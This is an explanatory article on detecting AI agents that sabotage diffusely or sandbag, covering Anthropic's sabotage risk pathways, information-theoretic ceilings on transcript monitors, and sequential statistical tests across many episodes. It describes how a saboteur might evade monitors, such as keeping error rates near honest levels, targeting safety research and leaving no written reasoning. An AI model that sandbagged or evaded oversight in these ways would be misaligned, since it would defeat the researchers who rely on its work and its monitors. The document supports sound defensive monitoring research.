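# Monitoring whole AI trajectories and many episodes for cumulative sabotage

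## Cumulative sabotage and what a monitor can look at

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. Companies use agents for software, data analysis and research, including research into AI itself, and people closely check only part of the agents' work. Cumulative sabotage is deliberate harm that an agent spreads over many small actions, none of which is incriminating alone. A monitor watches the agent for signs of misconduct. It can be a person or a statistical test, but is often a second AI model that reads the agent's records. A monitor has a fair chance of catching an agent that wipes a database, because that single act is evidence of misconduct. When an agent instead does its job slightly worse than it could, the evidence is mostly in the pattern across many actions, so the monitor needs to see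 enough of them to detect it.

### Two agents

Two hypothetical research agents both fix code, run experiments and report results. One is honest and makes a subtle error in 5% of its tasks. The other is equally capable but wants the research to fail, so it adds enough deliberate errors to raise its rate to 6%. Over 10,000 tasks, the honest agent makes about 500 errors. The sabotaging agent makes about 600, of which 100 are deliberate.

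Suppose a reviewer finds one of these errors, such as a line of code that drops the last day of data from an experiment. Honest agents make that mistake too. An error is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the sabotaging agent as from the honest one (6% divided by 5%), so finding one should raise a 1% suspicion of sabotage to about 1.2%. Even a reviewer who knew that the agent was a saboteur could not pick out the deliberate errors, because five in six of its errors are ordinary.

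A hundred extra errors in ten thousand tasks would be tolerable in much work, but they matter more in research because results depend on earlier results. If a conclusion depends on 20 tasks that must all be done correctly, and nobody corrects the errors along the way, the honest agent reaches the correct conclusion about 36% of the time and the sabotaging agent about 29%. The saboteur can also choose where to make its errors. If a tenth of the work is safety research and the saboteur makes all 100 deliberate errors there, the error rate in that tenth is 15%, while the overall rate is still 6%.

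### What sets it apart from its neighbours

A dramatic act, such as an agent copying a model's files to an outside server, is incriminating by itself, so anyone who sees it once can respond. An agent that does this only has to escape notice on a few occasions. An agent that sabotages cumulatively has to look unremarkable all the time, but it has much less to hide on any one day.

Honest errors are harder to distinguish from sabotage, because a deliberate bug and an innocent one can be identical. An error is deliberate if the agent could have done the task properly and would have done so had success suited its aims. This definition doesn't assume consciousness or malice. It implies that honest errors should be more common on difficult tasks, while deliberate ones should be more common where failure serves the agent's aims. A monitor can look for these patterns once it has many errors to compare.

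An agent is reward hacking when it pursues a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The result can be as useless as sabotaged work, but the damage is a by-product of pursuing the score. Reward hacking also tends to leave evidence in the individual piece of work, such as the hard-coded answers in this example.

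### How one developer describes the threat

AI developers have begun to include this threat in their own risk assessments. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined its model Claude Opus 4. The company published the report as practice for obligations that its own safety policy may later impose. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that misaligned autonomous actions (actions at odds with what the developer intends) contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That definition is broader than cumulative sabotage, but it excludes hard-coded test answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

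Anthropic listed nine pathways to such harm. For each, it judged how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency), how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity), and how much reassurance monitoring and related safeguards gave.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate |
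| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Low | Low | Weak |
| Escape to outside servers and autonomous operation | Low | High | Strong |
| Persistent unauthorised copy running inside the company | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Research sabotage within other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
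| Decision sabotage within major governments | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Cumulative sabotage corresponds most closely to diffuse sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and Anthropic gives mundane examples of it, such as buggy code, fake data, slow experiments, unpromising ideas, and a wrong answer about what is causing a bug. A model that sandbags diffusely would do these things "more often than expected given their general capability level", and any single act could amount to "unsystematically taking easy opportunities to act inept when they arise". Catastrophic impact would be hard to achieve this way because it would probably require very frequent errors, yet the errors must not be dramatically more frequent or severe than people would expect from the model's work in other fields. The 6% agent is a milder case than Anthropic had in mind.

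Targeted sabotage of the same research would involve a few well-chosen acts, each fairly clearly misaligned but rare enough for people to overlook. Anthropic expected that catching even a low percentage of these attempts would probably be enough, because one clear case would prompt a wider response. Diffuse sandbagging produces no such clear case, which helps explain the gap between "moderate" and "weak" in the table.

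Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk from this pathway to be low, mostly for reasons other than monitoring. A model would need stable bad goals to underperform that often, and the company's tests had found no sign of them in Opus 4. People also took part in every critical piece of research, so Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time a given experiment or safeguard would take. METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the pathway added little expected catastrophic risk from this model.

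Where monitoring was used, it relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Anthropic thought it fairly likely that a model that regularly sandbagged would mention its intentions there, or elsewhere in its output, often enough for someone to catch it. But it noted that when both the motive and the method are obvious from the context, the model may not reason about them at all, which would leave the monitor with nothing to read. METR put more weight on this problem and listed it as a significant issue. It argued that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making this obvious, though it thought this unlikely.

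Anthropic kept the pathway and the "weak" rating for monitoring in its later assessments. In the February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the possible slowdown from threefold to fourfold. In the April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it lowered its reassurance about the model's inclinations from strong to moderate and conceded that low-level sandbagging probably needs no written reasoning and may resemble innocent error. But it argued that rare, mild sandbagging, which might escape notice, would do little damage, while researchers who watch the quality of the model's work would notice frequent, severe sandbagging.

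The argument is persuasive for very small and very large increases in the error rate, but disputed for those in between. If the rate rose from 5% to 6%, an increase of a fifth, probably no one would notice from day to day, especially when tasks vary in difficulty. Whether an increase that small can still do serious harm depends on how much of the research the agents do and how often people recheck it. The ratings are also the company's judgements about its own models rather than direct measurements.

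The pathway has stayed on the list since. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report puts diffuse sandbagging first of eight pathways and treats it as inherently hard to detect. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its overall estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change is not evidence for or against diffuse sandbagging.

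### The units of monitoring

The smallest unit a monitor can examine is a single action, such as a command, an edit or a message. Many safeguards work at this level and block an action or ask a person to approve it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use in which checking actions one at a time was not enough. A model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, through steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI concluded that monitoring should also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The model openly described what it was doing, so this was not cumulative sabotage, but the case shows that a sequence of actions can reveal something that no single action in it does.

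An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from start to finish. It produces one trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, chain of thought. A trajectory-level monitor evaluates that record as a whole. For the 6% agent, the monitor would evaluate one task's trajectory at a time, and 99 out of 100 trajectories would contain no deliberate error.

A still wider scope covers all the sessions of one agent. A session is one continuous interaction. When it ends, the agent's working context (the text it can draw on) normally resets. But the agent can leave files, notes or code for a later session to use, so a harmful project may be spread across records that each look complete. A monitor has to link the sessions to detect the project.

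The widest unit is a population of episodes, perhaps from thousands of copies of the same agent working for different people. The difference between 500 errors and 600 is visible only at this level. A cross-episode monitor combines evidence from many trajectories before it reaches a verdict, and it can work on one agent's sessions or on a whole population. It covers more but in less detail, so it may establish that an agent errs too often without being able to identify a single deliberate error.

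### Four designs and the evidence they need

In trajectory review, a person or a model reads a whole trajectory and judges whether something is wrong. This works only if the record is complete and the misconduct leaves some mark in it, such as a stated intention or a step that the task does not explain.

Tests over many episodes count outcomes and check whether the count is too high to be due to chance. They need many comparable, correctly graded tasks and an expected error rate for an honest agent. For the 5% and 6% agents, they need thousands of tasks.

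Anomaly detection on outputs looks for changes in what the agent produces, such as the length of its code, the kinds of function it calls, or the spread of its answers. It needs a record of normal output but no examples of sabotage. The idea long predates AI agents. *Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time* (2025), a paper on auditing privacy guarantees, describes the usual aim of statistical monitoring as detecting a shift in a data stream from a baseline period. An agent whose error rate has been 6% since its first day shows no such shift.

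Comparison with a trusted baseline avoids that problem because the standard comes from another system. It requires a system that people have reason to believe is honest, and that system's results on comparable tasks. Comparable tasks can be hard to find. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was not confident it could detect sandbagging from worse performance in particular research areas, because those areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

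### From scores to error rates

Most of these monitors output a suspicion score, a number for how likely it is that a trajectory or step contains misconduct. Someone chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores at or above it. The invented counts below are for a monitor that has scored 100 sabotaged trajectories and 1,000 honest ones on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Suspicion score | Sabotaged trajectories | Honest trajectories |
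|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 to 7 | 20 | 150 |
| 0 to 4 | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 8, the monitor flags 60 of the 100 sabotaged trajectories (a 60% detection rate) and 50 of the 1,000 honest ones (a 5% false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 5 raises the detection rate to 80% and the false-positive rate to 20%. The monitor is the same in both cases, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

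Two summary figures each combine both rates into one number. Balanced accuracy applies to one threshold. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a paper on monitors that judge a single request and response, defines it as the average of the probability that the monitor blocks a bad case and the probability that it approves a good one. At threshold 8 that gives (0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775, and at threshold 5 it gives (0.80 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.80. A monitor that approved everything would judge about 91% of the trajectories in the table correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

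AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the monitor scores a random sabotaged trajectory above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives 0.84 if a pair in the same band counts as half a success. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. A company with time to look at one honest trajectory in a thousand cares about the far left end of the curve, where false positives are rarest. That end matters even more because real sabotage is presumably much rarer than in the table, so most flags would fall on honest work.

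The same calculation works for a cross-episode monitor, with batches of episodes in place of single trajectories. Both cases require knowing which trajectories or batches contain sabotage. Experimenters know this because they inserted the sabotage themselves. A company monitoring its own agents at work has only the monitor's flags and what people find when they investigate them.

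## What a single transcript can reveal

A monitor that reads one trajectory can detect sabotage only from differences between the trajectories of honest and sabotaging agents. If both kinds of agent would produce the same trajectory equally often, reading it more carefully does not help. In *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026), Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University turned this into a numerical limit on how well a monitor can tell the two apart. The limit applies to a person, a short program or an AI model of any ability, as long as it sees only one trajectory.

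### The ceiling and its proof

Let P0 be the probability distribution of honest trajectories and P1 the distribution of trajectories from a system that breaks the rules. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every monitor M that reads a single trajectory,

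balanced accuracy of M ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P0, P1).

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of trajectories that the monitor approves. It approves an honest trajectory with probability P0(A) and blocks a violating one with probability 1 − P1(A). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

½ [P0(A) + 1 − P1(A)] = ½ + ½ [P0(A) − P1(A)].

"The trajectory falls in A" is an event, so the last bracket cannot exceed TV. A randomized monitor is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it cannot perform better than the best of them.

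A monitor can reach the ceiling by applying the likelihood-ratio test, which approves a trajectory whenever it is more probable under P0 than under P1. The test requires knowing both distributions exactly, which nobody does for real agents. Honest agents also differ by model, task and instructions, so there is no single honest distribution. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting AI-written text, raises the same difficulty about human writing.

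The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges. Schnell derives it from the detector's error rate. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the best possible detector has an error rate of ½ (1 − TV), which is half the overlap between the distributions. The overlap depends only on the evidence, so a better classifier cannot reduce it.

### The ceiling for the 6% agent

Suppose a monitor can always tell whether an agent got its task wrong, but deliberate errors look exactly like ordinary ones. The monitor can then best distinguish the two hypothetical agents by whether a trajectory contains an error, which is true of 5% of the honest agent's trajectories and 6% of the saboteur's. TV is therefore 0.01, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 50.5%. A monitor achieves this by flagging every error, so it flags 6% of the saboteur's trajectories and approves 95% of the honest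 agent's. If the saboteur puts all its deliberate errors into safety research, the error rates there are 15% for the saboteur and 5% for the honest agent, and the best possible balanced accuracy on that work rises to 55%.

AUROC also has an upper bound. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a review of methods for detecting AI-written text, gives the bound as ½ + TV − TV²/2 and credits it to Sadasivan and colleagues. When TV is 0.01, the bound is about 0.51.

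All of this depends on which trajectories one compares.

| Comparison | TV | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the honest agent's trajectories and all the saboteur's | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| All the honest agent's trajectories and only those with a deliberate error | 0.95 | 97.5% |
| Trajectories with an ordinary error and those with a deliberate error | 0 | 50% |

The monitor that achieves the 97.5% flags every error, deliberate or not. If an experiment only tests whether a monitor can distinguish sound work from work with planted bugs, the detection rate can therefore be high without showing whether the monitor recognises sabotage.

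### Signals that would raise the ceiling

Schnell notes that adding to a record without removing anything cannot make the best detector worse, though it may not make it better.

The chain of thought is the most promising addition for telling deliberate errors from ordinary ones. Suppose the saboteur mentions its intention in half the trajectories where it plants an error, and honest agents never write anything similar. TV between the two kinds of error then rises from 0 to 0.5, and the ceiling rises from 50% to 75%. The type of error can also help. If 30% of deliberate errors involve dropping inconvenient data, compared with 10% of ordinary errors, that difference alone gives a TV of 0.2 and a ceiling of 60%.

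A confession doesn't raise the TV between the two agents as a whole, though. The saboteur does no sabotage in 99% of its trajectories, so TV stays at 0.01 if those look honest. Even if the saboteur confessed every time it sabotaged a task, a monitor that flagged only confessions would catch 1% of its trajectories with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. Flagging every error gets the same score, but a flagged confession would be close to proof of sabotage, and balanced accuracy doesn't reflect that difference. TV between the agents rises only if a signal appears in the saboteur's ordinary work, for instance if it often considers in its reasoning whether a task is worth spoiling and decides against it.

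*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much reading an agent's reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy. It compares the best monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought with the best monitor that reads only the prompt. The gain is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the attribute of interest, given the prompt. This measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the attribute. If I is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), the gain is at most ten percentage points, and if I is zero there is no gain. Reasoning can reveal a lot about what the agent will produce and still add no information about the attribute. The analysis covers attributes that someone could judge from the output, such as whether code games its tests.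 Intention is harder to judge that way, because one bug can be deliberate and an identical one accidental.

A model's wrong answers can suggest that it is underperforming deliberately. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to detect faked impairment. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about a quarter right. Someone who gets 10 right out of 100 almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them. Small language models told to underperform favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats this preference as a possible signal and tests it by shuffling the options to see whether the model's choices follow the letter or the content. The paper concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated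 model could imitate an honest pattern of answers as well as an honest score. Both signals also require many questions with known answers, which a trajectory from ordinary software work seldom provides.

Adding a second monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that the existing one treats alike. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves this by describing each observer by the distinctions it can draw. For example, if two monitors both check only whether the tests pass, the second adds nothing. Mahran also proves that a monitor cannot detect messages hidden in a model's output if and only if hiding them does not change the frequency of any kind of output the monitor can distinguish. In the terms used above, TV measured over those kinds of output is then zero, even if a more detailed record would show a difference.

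More text of the same kind does not necessarily help a monitor. Xu found that when the total variation distance (TV) was zero, monitors performed at chance whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64. More independent samples can help, however. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, the TV between batches of independent samples approaches 1 as the batches grow.

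### Properties that belong to several runs

A single record can show that an agent broke a rule about individual runs, such as "Do not write to the network after reading a file." Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one execution. They call any property of a system's whole set of possible traces a hyperproperty, which can include rules about how runs relate to each other.

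Their main example is noninterference, the rule that secret inputs must not affect what an unauthorised user sees. Guo (2024) explains the underlying idea in the lecture notes *Language-Based Security*. An output depends on an input if two executions exist in which only that input differs and the output differs too, so one execution cannot show dependence. In its simpler forms, noninterference is a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that any violation can be proved with at most two of the system's traces.

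A single transcript also cannot establish sandbagging, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the model could have succeeded. Showing that requires running the task again with one condition changed, such as whether the model believes it is being tested, and finding that the model does better.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built this comparison into their experiment. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some task by at least ten percentage points, with statistical significance over 100 samples. A separate team had to find the sandbaggers without the password. In its first round, relying mainly on transcripts and prompting, that team classified one of five models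 correctly. It missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging, some of which had suspicious habits. Transcript reading worked least well on sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model. These had learned to underperform directly in training and didn't need to reason about it in writing, so a model that planned its sandbagging might be easier to catch.

A limit on the error rate is also a hyperproperty, but no fixed number of runs can prove that it has been violated. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar rule, that a system's mean response time over all executions must stay below one second. However slow the observed runs are, enough fast ones could still bring the mean down. Similarly, a long enough stretch of correct work could bring a 6% error rate back to 5%. Many errors can make an innocent explanation improbable, but they can't rule it out.

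Engineers who check running software met this problem before AI agents existed. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains that standard monitoring techniques cannot handle hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several executions, and gives algorithms that process executions together or one after another. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes some hyperproperties for which no monitor can ever reach a verdict from finite observation, because the next trace might always supply what was missing.

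### Logical and statistical impossibility

Xu distinguishes two claims that people may conflate when they conclude that a monitor reading one trajectory is useless for all such properties.

The logical claim is that a single trajectory never proves a violation of noninterference. For any trajectory, one can construct a system that satisfies noninterference and another that violates it, both able to produce that trajectory, no matter how often each would do so. The statistical claim is that the total variation (TV) distance is zero for a particular pair of systems, so seeing the trajectory doesn't change the odds of which one produced it.

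If an agent made errors in 90% of its tasks, a single error would still prove nothing, but it would be 18 times as likely to come from this agent as from the honest one, and a monitor could reach a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. The 6% agent is hard to catch because its error rate is so close to the honest agent's, rather than because one error can't prove sabotage.

Some violating systems are provably indistinguishable from compliant ones. Mahran proves a version of this for sandbagging. A model that can draw every distinction a weaker model draws could in principle behave exactly like the weaker model, and an evaluator who sees only behaviour could not then tell them apart. The theorem establishes that such behaviour exists, but not that a real model could find it or carry it out, and an imperfect imitation may leave a detectable difference. Even that difference would not by itself prove concealment,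 because, as Mahran points out, behaviour reveals concealment only given an assumption about how honest agents behave.

### Why a monitor falls short

A monitor can also score well below its ceiling. Xu splits the distance between its balanced accuracy (BA) and a perfect score into irreducible, knowledge and utilisation parts:

1 − BA = [½ − ½ TV] + ½ [TV − TV_H] + [½ + ½ TV_H − BA].

H is the set of all monitors that could be built with given background knowledge, and TV_H is the largest difference in probability that any of them could detect. Suppose TV is 0.6, TV_H is 0.4 and the monitor scores 60%. Of the 40 points it lacks, 20 are irreducible because the evidence is not in the trajectory. Another 10 are due to missing knowledge, because recognising the evidence takes a fact the monitor doesn't have, such as that this project's data should include Sundays. The remaining 10 are a failure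 of utilisation, where the monitor had the evidence and the knowledge but still judged wrongly.

Each part needs a different remedy. A stronger model or clearer instructions may fix poor utilisation, but only additional evidence can reduce the irreducible part, which accounts for 49.5 of the 50 points for the 6% agent. The distinction between knowledge and utilisation is less clear, because it depends on a judgement about what a monitor should be expected to know.

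Anwar and colleagues similarly divide the error of chain-of-thought monitors, but they consider only how far a monitor falls short of an ideal one. Part of this shortfall comes from misreading what the reasoning implies about the agent's output, and part comes from misjudging the output itself. They expect the second part to matter more with current models.

### Testing monitors against a known ceiling

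An experimenter has to know TV to measure utilisation, so Xu simulated data leaks for which TV was known. In the simulation, a service handles several customers. One of them asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an assistant gives a value. The monitor sees the exchange and must block it if the value belongs to another customer.

There were 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four interchangeable values. The program drew two values at random and chose, with equal probability, which one belonged to the customer. Leaked and correct values therefore had the same distribution, which makes TV zero by construction. To make leaks visible, the program sometimes took the leaked value from a different kind of detail, so the assistant might give a blood group as a delivery address. TV equals the share of leaks taken from a different kind of detail.

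Xu tested nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, against a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the list for the requested detail. In a control condition, the leak was in theory just as visible, but recognising it required knowing which listed value the experimenter had designated.

| Condition | Ceiling | 20-line program | Mean of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
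| Leaked value looks like any other (TV = 0) | 50% | 50% | about 50% |
| Leaked value is of the wrong kind (TV = 1) | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |
| Leaked value is a designated one from the right list (TV = 1) | 100% | 50% | 49.8% |

No model could do better than chance in the first row, and the models lacked the knowledge needed for the third. The second row is surprising because all of these models presumably have the knowledge to tell a blood group from an address, yet the best scored 70%, and some gave nearly the same verdict regardless of the input.

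Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the detail requested. Across the seven models tested both ways, the mean rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to the ceiling. Where TV was zero, the instruction made no difference, as the theorem requires. Xu concludes that most of the shortfall came from not knowing what to check rather than from limited ability. The improvement supports that, but it leaves 16 points unexplained. Xu found no link between a model's general capability and its gap, but with only nine models, the test could have revealed only a large effect. The models also had to reply with only a verdict, in at most 40 tokens (a few dozen words at most), so they had no room to work through the exchange first.

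When a transcript contained no evidence either way, the models chose Xu's "cannot verify" option only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the honest exchanges. A confident verdict is therefore weak evidence that the transcript contained enough to judge.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to sabotage. The leaks came from a faulty service and were not deliberately hidden, and Xu describes the extension to sandbagging as an analogy. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might notice a misplaced blood group unprompted. The ceiling doesn't depend on the model, but nobody knows what TV is for a real saboteur. It is also much easier to write an instruction to check that a value is of the right kind than one that covers every way of doing research slightly badly.

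### The benchmark that two AI judges approved

In an earlier version of this test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand instead of drawing them at random. The pairs were supposed to give no clue to which value was leaked. Two leading language models each reviewed all 40 kinds of detail and approved every one.

A count showed they were wrong. In 25 of the 28 pairs whose values had a natural order, the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one. If the order had been random, an imbalance that large would occur about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could beat chance by blocking large values, without using any information about leaks.

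Three findings changed when the test was corrected. One model that had seemed stuck at 50% under every protocol reached 79%. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but on the corrected test it made them better. Models given the customer's true record had scored 90%, apparently by using it well, but they dropped to 68.2% because some of their success had come from the size of the values. Xu recommends proving mechanically that a benchmark contains no such clue, since a judge that checks examples for plausibility will tend to approve plausible ones.

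Sabotage experiments can have the same problem. When researchers write the sabotaged trajectories themselves, or ask a model to write them, the results may differ from honest work in length, style or the location of the error. A monitor that relies on these differences will have a higher detection rate than it would on an agent with its own reasons to sabotage. Random assignment solved the problem for a list of addresses, but it is much harder to apply to a long software task, because nobody can list all the ways two trajectories might differ.

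## Statistical tests over many episodes

A monitor that has the outcome of each task can catch the agent that errs in 6% of its tasks by counting errors, because evidence from separate tasks adds up at a calculable rate. In the worked examples, the monitor is given the exact error rate of an honest agent, which is 5%.

### A fixed number of tasks

The simplest test sets the number of tasks in advance, counts the errors and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. Suppose an honest agent should trigger the alarm at most 1% of the time and the 6% agent should trigger it 90% of the time. Those two requirements determine how many tasks the test needs.

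In n tasks, the honest agent makes 0.05n errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × n), or 0.218√n. The saboteur makes 0.06n errors, with a standard deviation of 0.237√n. For large n both counts follow a bell curve, which lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time and more than 1.28 below it 10% of the time. The limit therefore has to satisfy

0.05n + 2.33 × 0.218√n = 0.06n − 1.28 × 0.237√n.

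This gives √n ≈ 81 and n ≈ 6,600. Over that many tasks, the honest agent makes about 330 errors and the saboteur makes about 396, of which about 66 are deliberate. The limit is 371 errors. The same calculation gives these figures for other saboteurs.

| Saboteur's error rate | Checked tasks needed | Deliberate errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 320 | 16 |
| 7% | 1,700 | 35 |
| 6% | 6,600 | 66 |
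| 5.5% | 25,500 | 128 |
| 5.1% | 622,000 | 622 |

The subtler the saboteur, the more damage it does before the alarm. The reason is that the excess grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n. If p is the honest error rate and δ is the gap between the two rates, setting the excess nδ equal to 3.61 standard deviations (2.33 + 1.28) gives

n ≈ 3.61² × p(1 − p) / δ² ≈ 0.62 / δ².

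Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks and doubles the number of deliberate errors, which is nδ, or about 0.62/δ. (The table's figures are slightly higher for large gaps because the saboteur's own count also varies more.)

For the two agents that did 10,000 tasks each, this test would catch the saboteur about 98% of the time. But an alarm shows only that the error rate is above 5%. An honest but slightly less capable agent would trigger it just as often, so someone still has to find out why the rate is high.

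### Testing after every task

A fixed test gives no result until the last task, even if the evidence is overwhelming halfway through. Repeating it every day and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance for one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true) is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis.

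Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, allows a check after every task. It uses a running total that starts at zero and measures how much better a 6% error rate fits the record than a 5% rate.

1. If the agent makes an error, add ln(0.06/0.05) = 0.182.
2. If it succeeds, subtract 0.0106, because ln(0.94/0.95) = −0.0106.
3. If the total reaches ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5, raise the alarm.
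4. If it falls to ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.3, accept the agent as honest.
5. Otherwise, check another task.

About 17 successes cancel one error. A hundred tasks with seven errors raise the total by 0.29, and a hundred with five errors lower it by 0.09.

For the 6% agent, the total rises by an average of 0.00099 per task. Nine runs in ten end at 4.5 and the tenth at −2.3, so the average end point is 3.8, which takes about 3,900 tasks to reach. That is 41% fewer than the fixed test needs, and the agent makes about 39 deliberate errors instead of 66. The test clears an honest agent after about 2,400 tasks on average. An unlucky run can still last longer than the fixed test.

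### A change in behaviour

Clearing an agent for good makes little sense if it might begin to sabotage later. But without the lower limit, the total would fall to about −9.4 after 10,000 honest tasks. If the agent then switched to a 6% error rate, the total would take some 14,000 tasks to return to zero, and the alarm could not sound before then.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, never lets the total fall below zero. After each task, the new total is

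S = max(0, previous S + 0.182 for an error or − 0.0106 for a success).

Old successes can't build up as credit against later failures, so with the alarm threshold at 4.5, the test detects a rise from 5% to 6% after about 3,500 further tasks on average. Because the test compares the agent with a known standard, it also detects an agent whose rate was 6% from the first day.

However, the test is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Its users therefore measure the average number of tasks between false alarms, which is roughly 90,000 here. Raising the limit by 1 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but delays detection by about 1,000 tasks.

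Zhou and colleagues use a related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, in a form that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It starts a separate test at every possible moment of change and adds up the results, using weights that sum to one. Later starting points share the remaining weight, so detecting a late change requires stronger evidence.

### Betting against honesty

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Statisticians often explain it as the money a bettor holds. The bettor starts with one dollar and bets against the agent. Each error multiplies the money by 1.2, and each success multiplies it by 0.9895. If the agent's true error rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.9895 ≈ 1. If the rate is 6%, the money tends to grow. The logarithm of the bettor's money is exactly Wald's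 running total.

If the agent is honest, the chance that the bettor's dollar ever grows to 1/α dollars is at most α (Ville's inequality). An alarm set at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off for an honest agent, however often someone checks the bettor's wealth. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100 dollars. The game is fair, so the bettor's average final wealth is at most one dollar. If more than 1% of runs reached 100 dollars, the average would be higher than that.

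The 6% agent takes about 4,600 tasks on average to trigger this alarm. That is more than in Wald's test, but this test never clears an agent, so it eventually catches every such agent.

The bet described so far is designed for a 6% error rate, which a real monitor would not know in advance. If the agent errs in 10% of its tasks, the same bet takes about 530 tasks, while one designed for 10% takes only 220. A bettor can put half the dollar on each bet and count the combined winnings. Either half must then grow 200-fold to set off the alarm alone, which takes about 5,300 tasks for the 6% agent and 260 for the 10% agent. Not knowing the saboteur's rate therefore delays the alarm fairly little.

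*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tested this approach on simulated players. In a small soccer game on a grid, an attacker followed an optimal strategy but sometimes switched to a timid one. The number of moves needed to detect this scaled with the inverse square of the share of timid play, as the theory predicts. In a second game, a predator that should have moved at random sometimes chased its prey. The monitor was not given the share of chasing moves, so it averaged bets on several possible shares, and the same scaling held.

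These tests used the exact probability of every move under the approved strategy. A monitor of language-model agents lacks such probabilities because nobody can write them down for honest software work, so the examples here use error counts.

### Adding up weak suspicion scores

Much of an agent's work has no clear right answer, and the monitor may have only a suspicion score for each trajectory. Suppose sabotage raises this score by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the saboteur sabotages 5% of its episodes. On single trajectories, the monitor is barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.58.

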